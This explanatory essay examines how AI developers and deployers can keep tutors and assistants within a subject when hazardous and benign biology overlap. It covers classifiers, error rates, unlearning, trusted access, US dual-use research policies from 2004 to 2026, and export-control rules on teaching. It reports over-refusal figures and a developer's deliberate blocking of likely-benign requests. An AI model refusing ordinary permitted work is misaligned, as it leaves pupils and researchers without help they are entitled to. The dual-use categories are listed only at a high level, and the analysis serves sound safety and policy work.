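# Limiting AI Systems to a Subject When Safe and Dangerous Knowledge Overlap

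## Why is it hard to limit an AI system to a safe subject?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions in almost any field. A company called the developer trains the model and sets its basic safeguards. An organisation called the deployer builds a product on the model, such as a school's chemistry tutor or a farm service's advice line, and often wants that product to stick to one field. Some of these fields contain dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, so a product can stay within its field and still give dangerous help.

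A secondary school might instruct its AI biology tutor, at the start of every conversation, to answer questions about biology and decline everything else. The tutor would then explain how cells divide but politely decline to give last night's football score. However, a question about how to make a virus spread more easily between people is also a biology question, so the school's instruction gives the model no reason to decline it. If the tutor does decline, it is because of something the developer did earlier.

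The tutor therefore needs two rules. A subject limit keeps a product to its subject, and a hazard line separates the help it gives within that subject from the help it withholds as dangerous. The football question is harmless even though it breaks the subject limit, while the virus question is well over the hazard line despite being about biology. A subject limit does have some safety value, since it keeps a biology tutor away from subjects such as computer hacking. But it does not reduce the hazards of biology itself, the subject that the tutor's users ask about all day.

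Blocking all of biology would remove the hazards, but it would also block a vast amount of safe research. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 test prompts for checking which biology questions a model refuses, points out that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of published biomedical articles concern matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or engineering organisms that could start a pandemic. The paper also describes the threshold of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line", and deciding where on that gradient a model should start refusing is the harder part of the problem.

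### Why the concepts overlap

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two medical examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Lowering blood pressure can harm or heal, depending on the dose and who uses it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar history for botulinum toxin, which several nations pursued as a weapon and doctors now use in minute amounts to treat migraines and muscle spasms.

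School chemistry has the same overlap between safe and dangerous knowledge on a smaller scale. Pupils learn to predict what forms when two substances react, and whether the reaction gives off heat or gas. This teaches them why some household cleaners carry a warning against mixing. The same principles apply to reactions that somebody might want to misuse. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists predicting chemical reactions among the abilities that drive scientific progress and could also help people create biological threats, although school chemistry is far less advanced than that.

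To decide when to spray, a farmer needs to know how a fungal disease spreads through a wheat crop and what weather favours it. A person who wanted to ruin a harvest would start from the same facts, so Marshall and colleagues include crop fungi and livestock viruses among the agents their prompts cover.

Hazardous and benign knowledge also overlap inside the models. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) note in *Mark, Don't Erase* that the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keyword rules do not separate them. They gave a model with 14 billion parameters exam questions on hazardous biology and on ordinary virology. For each question, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while it processes text) just before the answer, and plotted them in two dimensions. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the ordinary virology questions.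 This figure is rough, because reducing 5,120 dimensions to two can make the groups look closer than they are. In practice, a version of the model trained simply to refuse hazardous questions also refused 97 of the 166 ordinary virology questions.

### What could mark the line

If the subject of a request does not show whether the request is dangerous, some other feature has to. The other candidates are the substance or organism involved, the kind of help requested, the level of detail, the purpose, and who is asking.

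Subject is the easiest criterion to check and the least precise. A developer that blocks all of biology will stop most of the dangerous questions, but will also block harmless ones, such as how photosynthesis works.

A list of named substances and organisms is narrower, and it has a precedent in law. Wybitul (2025) notes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention name controlled compounds and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. But it is hard to judge a question by the names in it. A pupil's essay on the Black Death, for example, will mention a dangerous bacterium throughout. The prompts written by Marshall and colleagues reflect this difficulty. Some ask for harmless or commonly known information about risky topics, which they think a model should never refuse to give. Others concern risky methods that aren't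 specific to any organism, so a list of names doesn't help.

An AI system can explain a principle, summarise published work, write a protocol or work out why an experiment failed, and the kind of help matters. OpenAI considers step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting especially risky in the wrong hands. This may be because they provide more uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a system beyond what other sources give. Textbooks already explain the principles, whereas troubleshooting usually takes an experienced colleague.

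Another way to separate safe from dangerous knowledge is by level of detail. OpenAI trains its models to give the general public high-level insight into dual-use topics but to withhold actionable help, meaning enough detail for a novice to carry out a harmful task. This looks like the most promising approach for a school tutor, because pupils need to understand far more than they need to carry out. But detail is a matter of degree. There is no natural stopping place between the statement that vaccine makers grow viruses and a full laboratory manual, so two careful experts could easily stop at different points.

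Most people who call a question dangerous are thinking of the asker's purpose, which a model cannot observe. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunology student and somebody planning harm might ask it in identical words. A model can consider the reason a user gives, but the user can make it up. Even an honest reason may be mistaken. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

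The text of a request usually shows its subject, the substance involved, the kind of help wanted and the level of detail. It mostly doesn't show who is asking or why, and closer reading won't supply that information. A biosafety certificate or a post at a known laboratory is much harder to fabricate than a sentence in a chat window, so Wybitul proposes tying the most sensitive categories of answer to such credentials.

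### Where the line can be enforced

A written limit on which subjects an AI system may cover has to be enforced somewhere in the system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes measures that change the model itself from measures that operate around it. The first group includes training data and model training, and the second includes classifiers, the deployer's instructions and account checks.

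The earliest way to limit a model is to remove documents from its training data, so that it never learns from them. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for the narrowest and most dangerous part of biology, but it withholds the knowledge from every user, including fully credentialed vaccine researchers. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that developers struggle to find all the dangerous material without damaging the model's useful knowledge of biology, and that worrying capabilities can emerge from combinations of harmless-looking data. Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is difficult because hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so unconstrained changes to the model's weights (the numbers that encode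 what it has learned) also degrade its abilities in legitimate science.

In model training, the developer leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model behaves. The developer shows the model examples of declining some requests and answering others helpfully, and the model learns to imitate them. This allows finer distinctions than deleting documents does. For example, a model can learn to explain a topic in general terms without giving a procedure, which is how OpenAI describes its own approach to dual-use requests.

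A classifier is a model that sorts requests or answers into categories, such as biology or not biology. Anthropic writes a set of rules on which content to allow or withhold, called a classifier constitution, and uses it to develop the classifier's training data. When the classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called a fallback. The checks cover files, web search results and the system's memory as well as the user's own words, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. An AI tutor that loads a textbook chapter on infectious disease could therefore set off the classifier even if the pupil asked only for a summary.

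The deployer's instructions are text that the model processes before the user's first message. They are the obvious place for a subject limit because they cost almost nothing and the deployer can rewrite them in an afternoon. A deployer can also use them to draw a line between safe and dangerous knowledge. But it would have to settle in a few sentences what Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting with outside experts, and the line would hold only as well as the model follows instructions. Deployers can use other tools too. The Frontier Model Forum counts downstream developers among those who can apply technical safeguards, and a school's supplier could add its own classifier.

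When a limit depends on who is asking, account checks are the place to enforce it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations. The newer *Claude Mythos 5.2* is also available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions and acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. Such arrangements are generally called trusted access. They solve very little for a school, because its users are teenagers without credentials and the product has to work at the ordinary level of safeguards.

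### Counting the mistakes

Wherever the line takes effect, it will sometimes fall in the wrong place. A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags as dangerous. A false negative is a dangerous request that it does not flag. Two further measures put these errors in proportion. Recall is the share of truly dangerous requests that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are truly dangerous. (For a classifier that sorts by subject, read "about biology" for "dangerous".)

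Suppose a general-purpose assistant receives 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. Its classifier flags nine of the ten, along with about 0.5% of the harmless requests. Wybitul gives 0.5% as the approximate rate of mistaken refusals for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous requests | 9 | 1 | 10 |
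| Harmless requests | 50 | 9,940 | 9,990 |
| Total | 59 | 9,941 | 10,000 |

The classifier produces 50 false positives and one false negative. Its recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its precision is 9 out of 59, or about 15%, so roughly five of every six flagged requests are harmless. Precision is low even though the classifier is not especially bad, because dangerous requests are so rare in this example that a small error rate on harmless requests produces many more false positives than true positives.

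If a developer sets a classifier to flag requests more readily, it tends to catch more of the dangerous ones (higher recall), but a smaller share of the requests it flags tends to be dangerous (lower precision). Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign, because it regards a missed dangerous request as potentially catastrophic and a needless fallback as an annoyance.

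A low overall false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate on one subject. Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of requests to a general assistant have to do with pathogens, which would be 85 of the 10,000 here. If all ten dangerous requests are among them, 75 harmless pathogen questions remain. In the worst case, all 50 false positives are among those 75, and the classifier blocks two thirds of the legitimate questions about pathogens while its overall false positive rate is still only 0.5%. Real errors would be more spread out, but they would tend to fall on pathogen questions because hazardous and ordinary biology overlap. A biology tutor gets a far larger share of its questions from this area of overlap than a general assistant does, so an error rate measured on general traffic could badly understate how often the tutor's pupils have harmless questions blocked.

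## How has research policy defined dangerous biology?

Governments had to decide which biology was dangerous well before AI developers did, because they fund much of the research. Since 2004, advisers and officials in the United States have tried several ways of combining which organism a project involves, what the project would do to it, and what an expert thinks of the likely result. Their rules apply to laboratory projects, not chatbot questions, but AI researchers have borrowed from them.

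### Lists of experiments and lists of organisms

The geneticist Gerald Fink chaired the committee behind the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report. The committee picked out seven classes of experiment that it wanted scientists to discuss before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

- render a vaccine ineffective
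- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent (better at causing disease), or make a harmless microbe virulent
- increase a pathogen's transmissibility
- alter its host range, meaning the species it can infect
- enable it to evade diagnosis or detection
- enable the weaponisation of a biological agent or toxin

Every class describes what an experiment would achieve, regardless of the organism. The committee wanted these experiments reviewed rather than banned. A researcher would declare the concern on a form that already went to the university's biosafety committee, which would usually let the project go ahead or refer it to a national body.

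The National Academies committee trusted self-governance by scientists more than regulations that tried to define appropriate research, because weighing an experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits takes scientific training and has to be done case by case. Most experiments on dangerous bacteria and viruses are meant to find out what makes them virulent, and even the experiments most open to misuse may help protect public health.

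*Biosecurity Policy in the US* (Lev and Samimian-Darash, 2014) recounts months of controversy over experiments that made a dangerous bird flu virus more transmissible. The United States Government (2012) then set out a narrower, more formal definition in its policy on "dual use research of concern", which named 15 agents and toxins and seven experimental effects. The effects were close to Fink's classes, but the policy dropped weaponisation as a separate item and added the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent. A project came under review only if it involved a listed agent and could reasonably be expected to produce a listed effect. The funding agency then judged whether the results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat".

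Projects that met all three conditions could usually continue, and the agency refused funding only as a last resort. It would first work out a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk, for instance by changing the experiment, adding security or taking care over what they published.

The United States Government (2024) merged this policy with a separate framework for pandemic pathogens and created two categories. Category 1 kept the three-part test but applied it to many more organisms, including all "select agents" (pathogens and toxins whose possession US law already regulates) and most other human pathogens in the two highest laboratory risk groups. The number of effects rose from seven to nine. Category 2 had no list of organisms. It covered any pathogen that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, and any pathogen that an experiment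 was likely to turn into such a threat. The four outcomes that counted were greater transmissibility, greater virulence and greater immune evasion in humans, and work with extinct or previously enhanced pandemic pathogens. Category 2 projects could also need approval from a senior official in the funding department.

### Why require three conditions?

Suppose that a policy lists agent A but not agent B, and that four teams at one university apply for money.

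The first team wants to know whether B, a microbe that lives harmlessly on leaves, could live on other plants. This might alter its host range, which is a listed effect, but B is not a listed agent, so the project needs no review. The second team is developing a faster hospital test for A. It works with a listed agent but expects no listed effect, so its project needs no review either. The third team hopes to make a weakened strain of A more stable, so that a vaccine keeps longer without refrigeration. This project meets both conditions and goes to the reviewers, who decide that nobody could use the results to cause harm without much more work. Only the fourth team, which expects to increase the transmissibility of A itself, receives special oversight.

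Each condition removes harmless work that the other two would leave in. Without the list of agents, the leaf project would need a review, and without the list of effects, so would the hospital test. If nobody exercised judgement, the vaccine project would count as dangerous. The order also saves effort, because an administrator can check a name against a list in minutes, while a panel of experts may need months. It therefore makes sense for the panel to see only the projects that remain.

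The disadvantage is that a dangerous project also has to meet all three conditions to trigger review. In classifier terms, adding a condition tends to raise precision but cannot raise recall. If agent B later turned out to destroy a major crop, the list would have exempted the first team's project from review.

### The rules in late 2026

President Trump overturned this arrangement on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directed officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research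 gives an organism new properties or strengthens existing ones. The order's definition repeated the seven effects of 2012 almost word for word but left out the 15 agents. Research on any infectious agent or toxin could now qualify if it might have "significant societal consequences".

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It describes a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach" and applies to any biological agent that can cause harm. Research cannot receive federal money if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven effects, and could result in significant negative societal consequences. Research that might produce such an effect is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and can receive federal money only after an independent panel reviews it and confirms that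 it falls outside the prohibited group.

The consequences of meeting the definition have changed along with its scope. A project that met the 2012 test got extra supervision, whereas one that meets the 2026 test gets no federal funding.

| | Agents covered | Effects | Usual result for covered work |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 2004 proposal | Any microbe | 7 | Review by scientists |
| 2012 policy | 15 named agents and toxins | 7 | Plan to reduce the risk |
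| 2024 policy, Category 1 | Select agents and other high-risk pathogens | 9 | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Actual or likely human pandemic pathogens | 4 | The same, with review by the department where applicable |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | 7 | No federal funding |

The July 2026 policy is in force in late 2026 and replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees. Projects paused under the suspension ordered in 2025 must wait until both steps are complete. The 2026 policy does not change the select agent regulations, so lists of organisms still determine who may keep a dangerous pathogen, even though they no longer determine which experiments need a review.

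Purely computational research, including the development of AI models, is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. If a laboratory plans to make an organism designed on a computer, the ordinary rules apply.

### Crops and livestock

These definitions have covered agriculture inconsistently. Fink's committee included plant pathogens in its class on virulence and crop diseases in its class on resistance to treatment. The 2012 policy mentioned harm to crops in its definition of concern, but its list of 15 agents included no plant pathogens, only livestock ones such as the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, alongside agents that infect people. The policy therefore would not have covered a project on a wheat fungus, whatever the project's aim.

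The 2024 policy covered plant pathogens through a section of the select agent list. However, its listed effects on detection, treatment and existing immunity referred only to human and veterinary medicine, so a plant pathogen could become resistant to crop treatments without producing a listed effect. Category 2 of the policy covered only threats to people.

Under the 2026 policy, any plant or animal pathogen can qualify, and trade losses in an important farm commodity can count as a significant negative consequence. The 2012 definition excluded almost everything a farm adviser ordinarily discusses, but the current one could cover it. This doesn't make advice on spraying wheat dangerous, since the farmer isn't trying to enhance the fungus. But a deployer that copied its definition of hazardous biology from a government policy would get quite different results depending on the policy's year.

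### Are the definitions any good?

A common objection to lists of dangerous agents is that they are always out of date. Biologists can now move traits between organisms, so a dangerous property need not stay in the species known for it. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) accept that lists create "bright lines" that are easy to follow, but object that lists adapt poorly to new technology and can give people an unwarranted sense of security.

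Officials had already tried to address this objection in 2024. Updated guidance could add agents to the Category 1 list, which also covered newly emerging agents if they required high-containment laboratories. Category 2 named no agents at all. Pannu and colleagues also think lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms, for example through export controls.

Events in 2025 suggest that lists also protect harmless research. The 2024 policy deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. After the executive order dropped the list, the government paused 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function research, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The seven effects include drug resistance, a central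 problem in treating tuberculosis, which may explain why so many of these projects were paused.

Effects are harder to check than names because a reviewer has to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. The 2024 policy therefore defined "reasonably anticipated" effects as those that experts in the field would expect with more than a trivial likelihood. The experts did not need high confidence, and highly unlikely outcomes did not count. The 2026 policy uses nearly the same wording to define research that has "the potential" for an effect. Neither policy gives a percentage, so two reviewers can disagree about the same proposal.

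Both policies also require researchers to keep checking as the work proceeds. This seems a sensible way to handle unexpected results, although the 2026 version is severe. A researcher whose project may now meet the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected result can make a researcher ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These rules might well lead cautious scientists to avoid the whole area.

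The most persistent complaint is vagueness. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded that the label had failed to clearly identify which research needed extra scrutiny. Lev and Samimian-Darash thought weighing risks against benefits was probably the most complicated part of the 2012 policy, and noted that it had received little attention. The current policy depends even more on such judgements because it has no list to narrow down the research first. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter oversight, told reporters in an article carried by Huxiu that the new policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broadly defined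 categories will impede the response to future outbreaks.

Fink's National Academies committee would have answered that some vagueness is unavoidable and that experts can resolve it case by case. This is much less convincing when the penalty for a doubtful case is a ban rather than a conversation with a biosafety committee. The committee also warned against creating a vague class of "sensitive but unclassified" biology, because it expected that deterring useful research would do more damage than occasionally publishing something dangerous. The 2026 policy gives doubtful cases to a single national panel, which should make decisions more consistent over time. But apart from the audits it may carry out, the panel sees only what researchers, universities and funders send to it.

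### From experiments to AI models

Pannu and colleagues saw a version of the same problem among AI developers, who were testing their models for dangerous biological abilities but had not agreed on which abilities to test for. Their 2024 paper set out what AI systems might contribute to each of the seven effects listed in the 2012 policy. A later version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), did the same for the categories in the 2024 policy and concentrated on models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, rather than on ordinary text. It appeared on 8 May 2025, three days after the order to revise or replace that policy.

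In both papers they kept the effects and dropped the list of agents. They recommended that evaluators test whether a model could simplify, speed up or enable work that leads to one of these effects, whatever the organism. Instead of having a reviewer judge each project, they proposed that evaluators look first at capabilities that could lead to pandemics in people, or to comparable outbreaks in animals, plants or the environment. In 2024 they argued that testing for every conceivable misuse would be impossibly broad, and that the resulting restrictions would sacrifice too much scientific knowledge. They also wanted developers to decide in advance which test results would trigger which precautions.

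This translation works reasonably well for a whole model, because a developer can test it before release with expert help and plenty of time. Even so, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, which shares several authors with Pannu's paper, that frameworks written for laboratories are inappropriate for overseeing biological AI models. Many of these models have a specific purpose that their developers know from the start, so a committee could review the plan before training. But the risky abilities of general-purpose models emerge unintentionally. A company that trains a chatbot has no equivalent of a virologist's research proposal, which states what the experiment should achieve.

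Hanke and colleagues also combine their conditions differently. A biological model would need a review if its developers can reasonably expect a capability of concern *or* plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data, so the rule covers more models than one that requires both. The second condition returns to the use of lists, but of datasets instead of organisms. Hanke and colleagues justify it partly by arguing that checking the data requires less subjective judgement than predicting what a model will be able to do.

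### From a project to a single question

A tutor or classifier has to judge one question at a time, and much more of the original test fails when applied this way. Suppose a pupil asks why bird flu spreads so easily among chickens but rarely between people. A good textbook answers this in a paragraph, and the pupil isn't going to alter the virus. But a crude classifier would find an agent on the 2012 list, the dangerous form of bird flu, and two listed effects, changes to transmissibility and host range.

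The mistake comes from changing what the second condition measures. In research policy, an effect counts if the work is likely to cause it. A question doesn't cause the effect, so a classifier can only check whether the question is about it. Much ordinary biology teaching is about dangerous effects, so the decision depends almost entirely on the third condition, the reviewer's judgement.

A model also has to make that judgement with far less information and time than research reviewers have. Under the 2026 policy, reviewers of a potentially dangerous project receive a full assessment of its risks and benefits, a plan for reducing the risks and the names of the key people. They have about 90 days to make a recommendation. A model usually has to respond within seconds to a request of a sentence or two. The request rarely shows what benefit the answer would bring, and the model cannot arrange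 an inspection a year later to check the outcome.

Research oversight also depends on researchers to report concerns about their own work. The 2024 policy defined dual-use research as research "conducted for legitimate purposes" and mainly addressed the risk that someone else might misuse the results. Scientists, who know their projects best, could therefore be asked to raise concerns first. An AI developer can't rely on users in the same way, because those with harmful purposes are the least likely to declare them.

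The names of these effects are still useful to developers writing rules for an AI system. "Enhancing transmissibility" is much more precise than "dangerous biology", and biologists will know what it means. But the policies don't address how much anyone may explain about transmissibility to a class of sixteen-year-olds, because they govern research, mostly federally funded research, and none of them covers a lesson about published findings.

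## How do export controls and chemical weapons law treat teaching?

Export law, unlike the research policies, has rules about teaching. A government that controls the export of sensitive equipment also has to control the knowledge of how to build it, or a foreign buyer could pay someone to explain. But universities teach much of that knowledge to foreign students. American officials have therefore had to decide when explaining something counts as exporting it, and their answers depend little on how dangerous the explanation is.

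### What counts as controlled technology

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern American exports of goods, software and technology, especially those with both civilian and military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them and maintains the Commerce Control List of sensitive items. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that an item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence.

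In these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" as "information necessary for" developing, producing, using or repairing an item, among other activities. The information can take any form, including a blueprint or a conversation. Sharing it within the United States can also count as an export. If an engineer in Ohio reveals controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country.

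Information on an item's basic function or purpose is not technology under the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of questions and answers about several definitions the Bureau revised that year. The EAR therefore do not control teaching a pupil that a fermenter is a tank for growing microbes.

For listed items, the test is narrower still. Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for the university's researchers, quotes the general rule that the controls apply to technology "required" for the development, production or use of items on the list. In the EAR, "required" refers to "only that portion" of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the features that put the item on the list. It doesn't cover everything a factory needs, such as electricity and basic arithmetic.

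The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates this with an imaginary product X, which is controlled if it operates at 400 megahertz or above. With technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that reaches 399 megahertz. Adding D and E takes it to 400 or more. The controlled version can't be built without A, B and C, but only D and E count as "required", because the other three are also used to make the uncontrolled version.

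This test suits the problem of overlapping knowledge well, because the safe and the sensitive product share most of their science and the test controls only the difference. By the same reasoning, a technique that every vaccine manufacturer uses would not become sensitive just because a weapons programme needed it too. The test resembles uplift, but it makes the comparison with a harmless product, whereas uplift is measured against what a person could learn elsewhere. A fact can be peculiarly responsible for a danger and still provide no uplift, because it is easy to find in libraries.

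The difference is harder to identify when there is no number like 400 megahertz. In one of the Bureau's examples, a company modifies a civil aircraft switch to work in a military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its civilian classification, and only the technology needed for the modification gets the stricter one. In 2015 the Bureau proposed a formal definition of "peculiarly responsible", but twelve commenters objected that it was confusing and would greatly expand the controls. The Bureau dropped the definition from the final rule, also called *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), and clarified the product X example instead.

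"Use" is narrower than it sounds, too. It normally means operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling *and* refurbishing an item, and information has to cover all six to count. Caltech points out that its researchers typically operate and maintain a fermenter and maybe repair it, so what they know about running one is not "use" technology. (Some entries on the list name a single activity, such as installation, and then that one is enough.)

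### Published information and fundamental research

Even "required" technology usually falls outside the EAR once somebody publishes it. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats information as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Publishing is itself exempt, so a scientist can send a foreign journal a paper on technology that would otherwise need a licence for every country except Canada.

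One commenter on the 2016 revisions called internet posting a loophole, since the website might be obscure and the post might not stay up for long. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the rule anyway, apparently for practical reasons. In its answer about patents, it said that export controls could not restrict access to patented information because anyone can obtain it from the public record and pass it on. Excluding published information from the controls therefore doesn't imply that the information is harmless.

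There are exceptions for material that a machine can use directly. A computer file for producing a firearm remains subject to the EAR, even on a public website, if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Encryption source code can also remain controlled in electronic form, even though a printed book of the same code is exempt. These exceptions resemble OpenAI's distinction between general insight and actionable help, because a machine can carry out much of the work from a ready-made file, while a reader has to understand a printed page before doing anything with it.

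The exclusion for fundamental research covers work in science, engineering and mathematics if researchers ordinarily publish and share the results and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an unrestricted project by British and American universities to find out which animals carry Marburg virus, which causes severe haemorrhagic fever. The two teams can discuss their methods and results freely, but they would need a licence to send a sample of the virus from the United States to Britain.

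If a scientist leaves a method out of a paper for security reasons, the omitted method comes under the EAR. Publishing the method would remove that restriction. This makes sense because a government can still protect a method that only a few people know, but it can't recall a journal article.

### Where it is taught, or what is taught?

The EAR also exclude what an academic institution teaches in a "catalog course", meaning one listed among its regular offerings, or in the teaching laboratory that goes with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security worded this exclusion without mentioning the content of the course.

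The Bureau applies this generously. According to one of its questions and answers, a university teacher needs no licence to teach a graduate course on the design and manufacture of very fast computer chips to a class with many foreign students. This holds even if the students come from countries to which chip exports generally need a licence, if the teacher discusses unpublished laboratory results, or if the course takes place at a foreign university. But the Bureau says a company's own private courses on high-performance machine tools are most likely subject to the EAR, because a business is not an academic institution.

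The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover weapons and other defence articles. They also control "technical data", but their exclusion for education works differently, because it depends on how general the knowledge is and not on where it is taught. The eCFR's *Technical data*, part of the government's online text of federal regulations, excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". An engineer can therefore explain Newton's laws to a foreign visitor in a missile factory, but the exclusion does not protect a professor who reveals unpublished design details of a particular missile in a lecture hall.

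In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to bring the two sets of rules closer together. It proposed exempting information only if it both concerned general principles commonly taught in schools and reached students through a catalogue course. The Bureau said it did not intend to change the scope of the exclusion. Twenty-seven commenters replied that the proposal would change it, because the words "general" and "commonly" could bring advanced or novel courses under the EAR. The Bureau agreed and restored the old wording.

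The commenters had a good point, since a university's most valuable courses are often the ones that nobody else teaches yet. A rule about venue is also easy to apply, because a dean can check a course catalogue without understanding the chemistry. But such a rule treats every course in the catalogue the same way. This is acceptable in the EAR because content already matters earlier, in the definitions of "technology" and "required". A rule about content applies wherever the information appears, but it leads to arguments over what counts as general.

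### The same chemistry in different settings

Suppose a professor of chemical engineering has worked out how to build a type of reaction vessel on the Commerce Control List. The professor's notes contain the details that are peculiarly responsible for the vessel's listed features. The notes are unpublished, and a sponsor's contract restricts their publication, so they don't qualify as fundamental research.

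| Setting | Do the EAR cover the information? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook on open sale | No | Anyone can buy it |
| Listed university course | No | An academic institution teaches it |
| Private company course | Most likely | A business teaches it |
| Private help to a foreign producer | Yes, and it may need a licence | The item and the destination |

The professor would still have to honour the contract, but that duty is separate from the EAR. The last row follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's answer to a professor whom a foreign company had asked for advice on manufacturing very small electronic devices. The chemistry, and any danger it carries, is the same in all four rows.

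Timing also matters. Once the textbook is on sale, its contents are published, so the professor can repeat them to the foreign producer. But a producer that pays for a consultant probably wants something that isn't in the book, such as why its own vessel keeps cracking. That advice would be new information and might need its own licence.

If the producer is making chemical weapons, another part of the EAR applies. It restricts certain activities by Americans, wherever they are, that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it can require a licence for performing "any contract, service, or employment" connected with such weapons. It applies to the help itself, so the professor probably couldn't avoid it by pointing out that everything was in the textbook.

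### The Australia Group's lists

The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of governments that dates from 1985, coordinates export controls on materials that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation sorts the entries on its common control lists into five categories:

- ingredients for chemical weapons
- chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment
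- biological equipment
- human and animal pathogens and toxins
- plant pathogens

The equipment categories include related technology and software. Participation is voluntary, and each government applies the controls through its own law. The group publishes its lists free of charge and encourages other countries, companies and universities to use them, according to the World Trade Organization's *International export regulations and controls*.

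When deciding whether to list an item, the Australia Group considers whether anyone has used or sought it for weapons, whether it has significant potential for such use, whether controlling it would hinder weapons programmes, and whether the control would be practical to enforce. A very poisonous chemical could fail the last test because industry uses it widely. An AI developer that used the lists as a catalogue of dangerous topics would also adopt these judgements about trade, even though a classifier can check for a common chemical as easily as a rare one.

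The lists also control the movement of listed items rather than discussion of them. A farm adviser might mention a listed plant pathogen several times a day without exporting anything. The Australia Group says its guidelines are not meant to impede trade or cooperation that could not contribute to weapons.

Definitions can make a list more precise. For certain categories of the Commerce Control List, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines toxins as "deliberately isolated preparations or mixtures" and excludes toxins that are present as contaminants of crops or food. A merchant's mouldy maize therefore falls outside the definition, even if it is seriously contaminated. A filter that matches the toxin's name would treat the merchant's question about safe storage the same way as a question about isolating the toxin.

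### The general purpose criterion

Wybitul cites the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for lists, but they are only one part of that treaty. They divide named chemicals into three groups, roughly by risk and by how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, while Schedule 3 includes some that factories produce in large quantities. The schedules determine which activities governments have to declare and which sites international inspectors visit.

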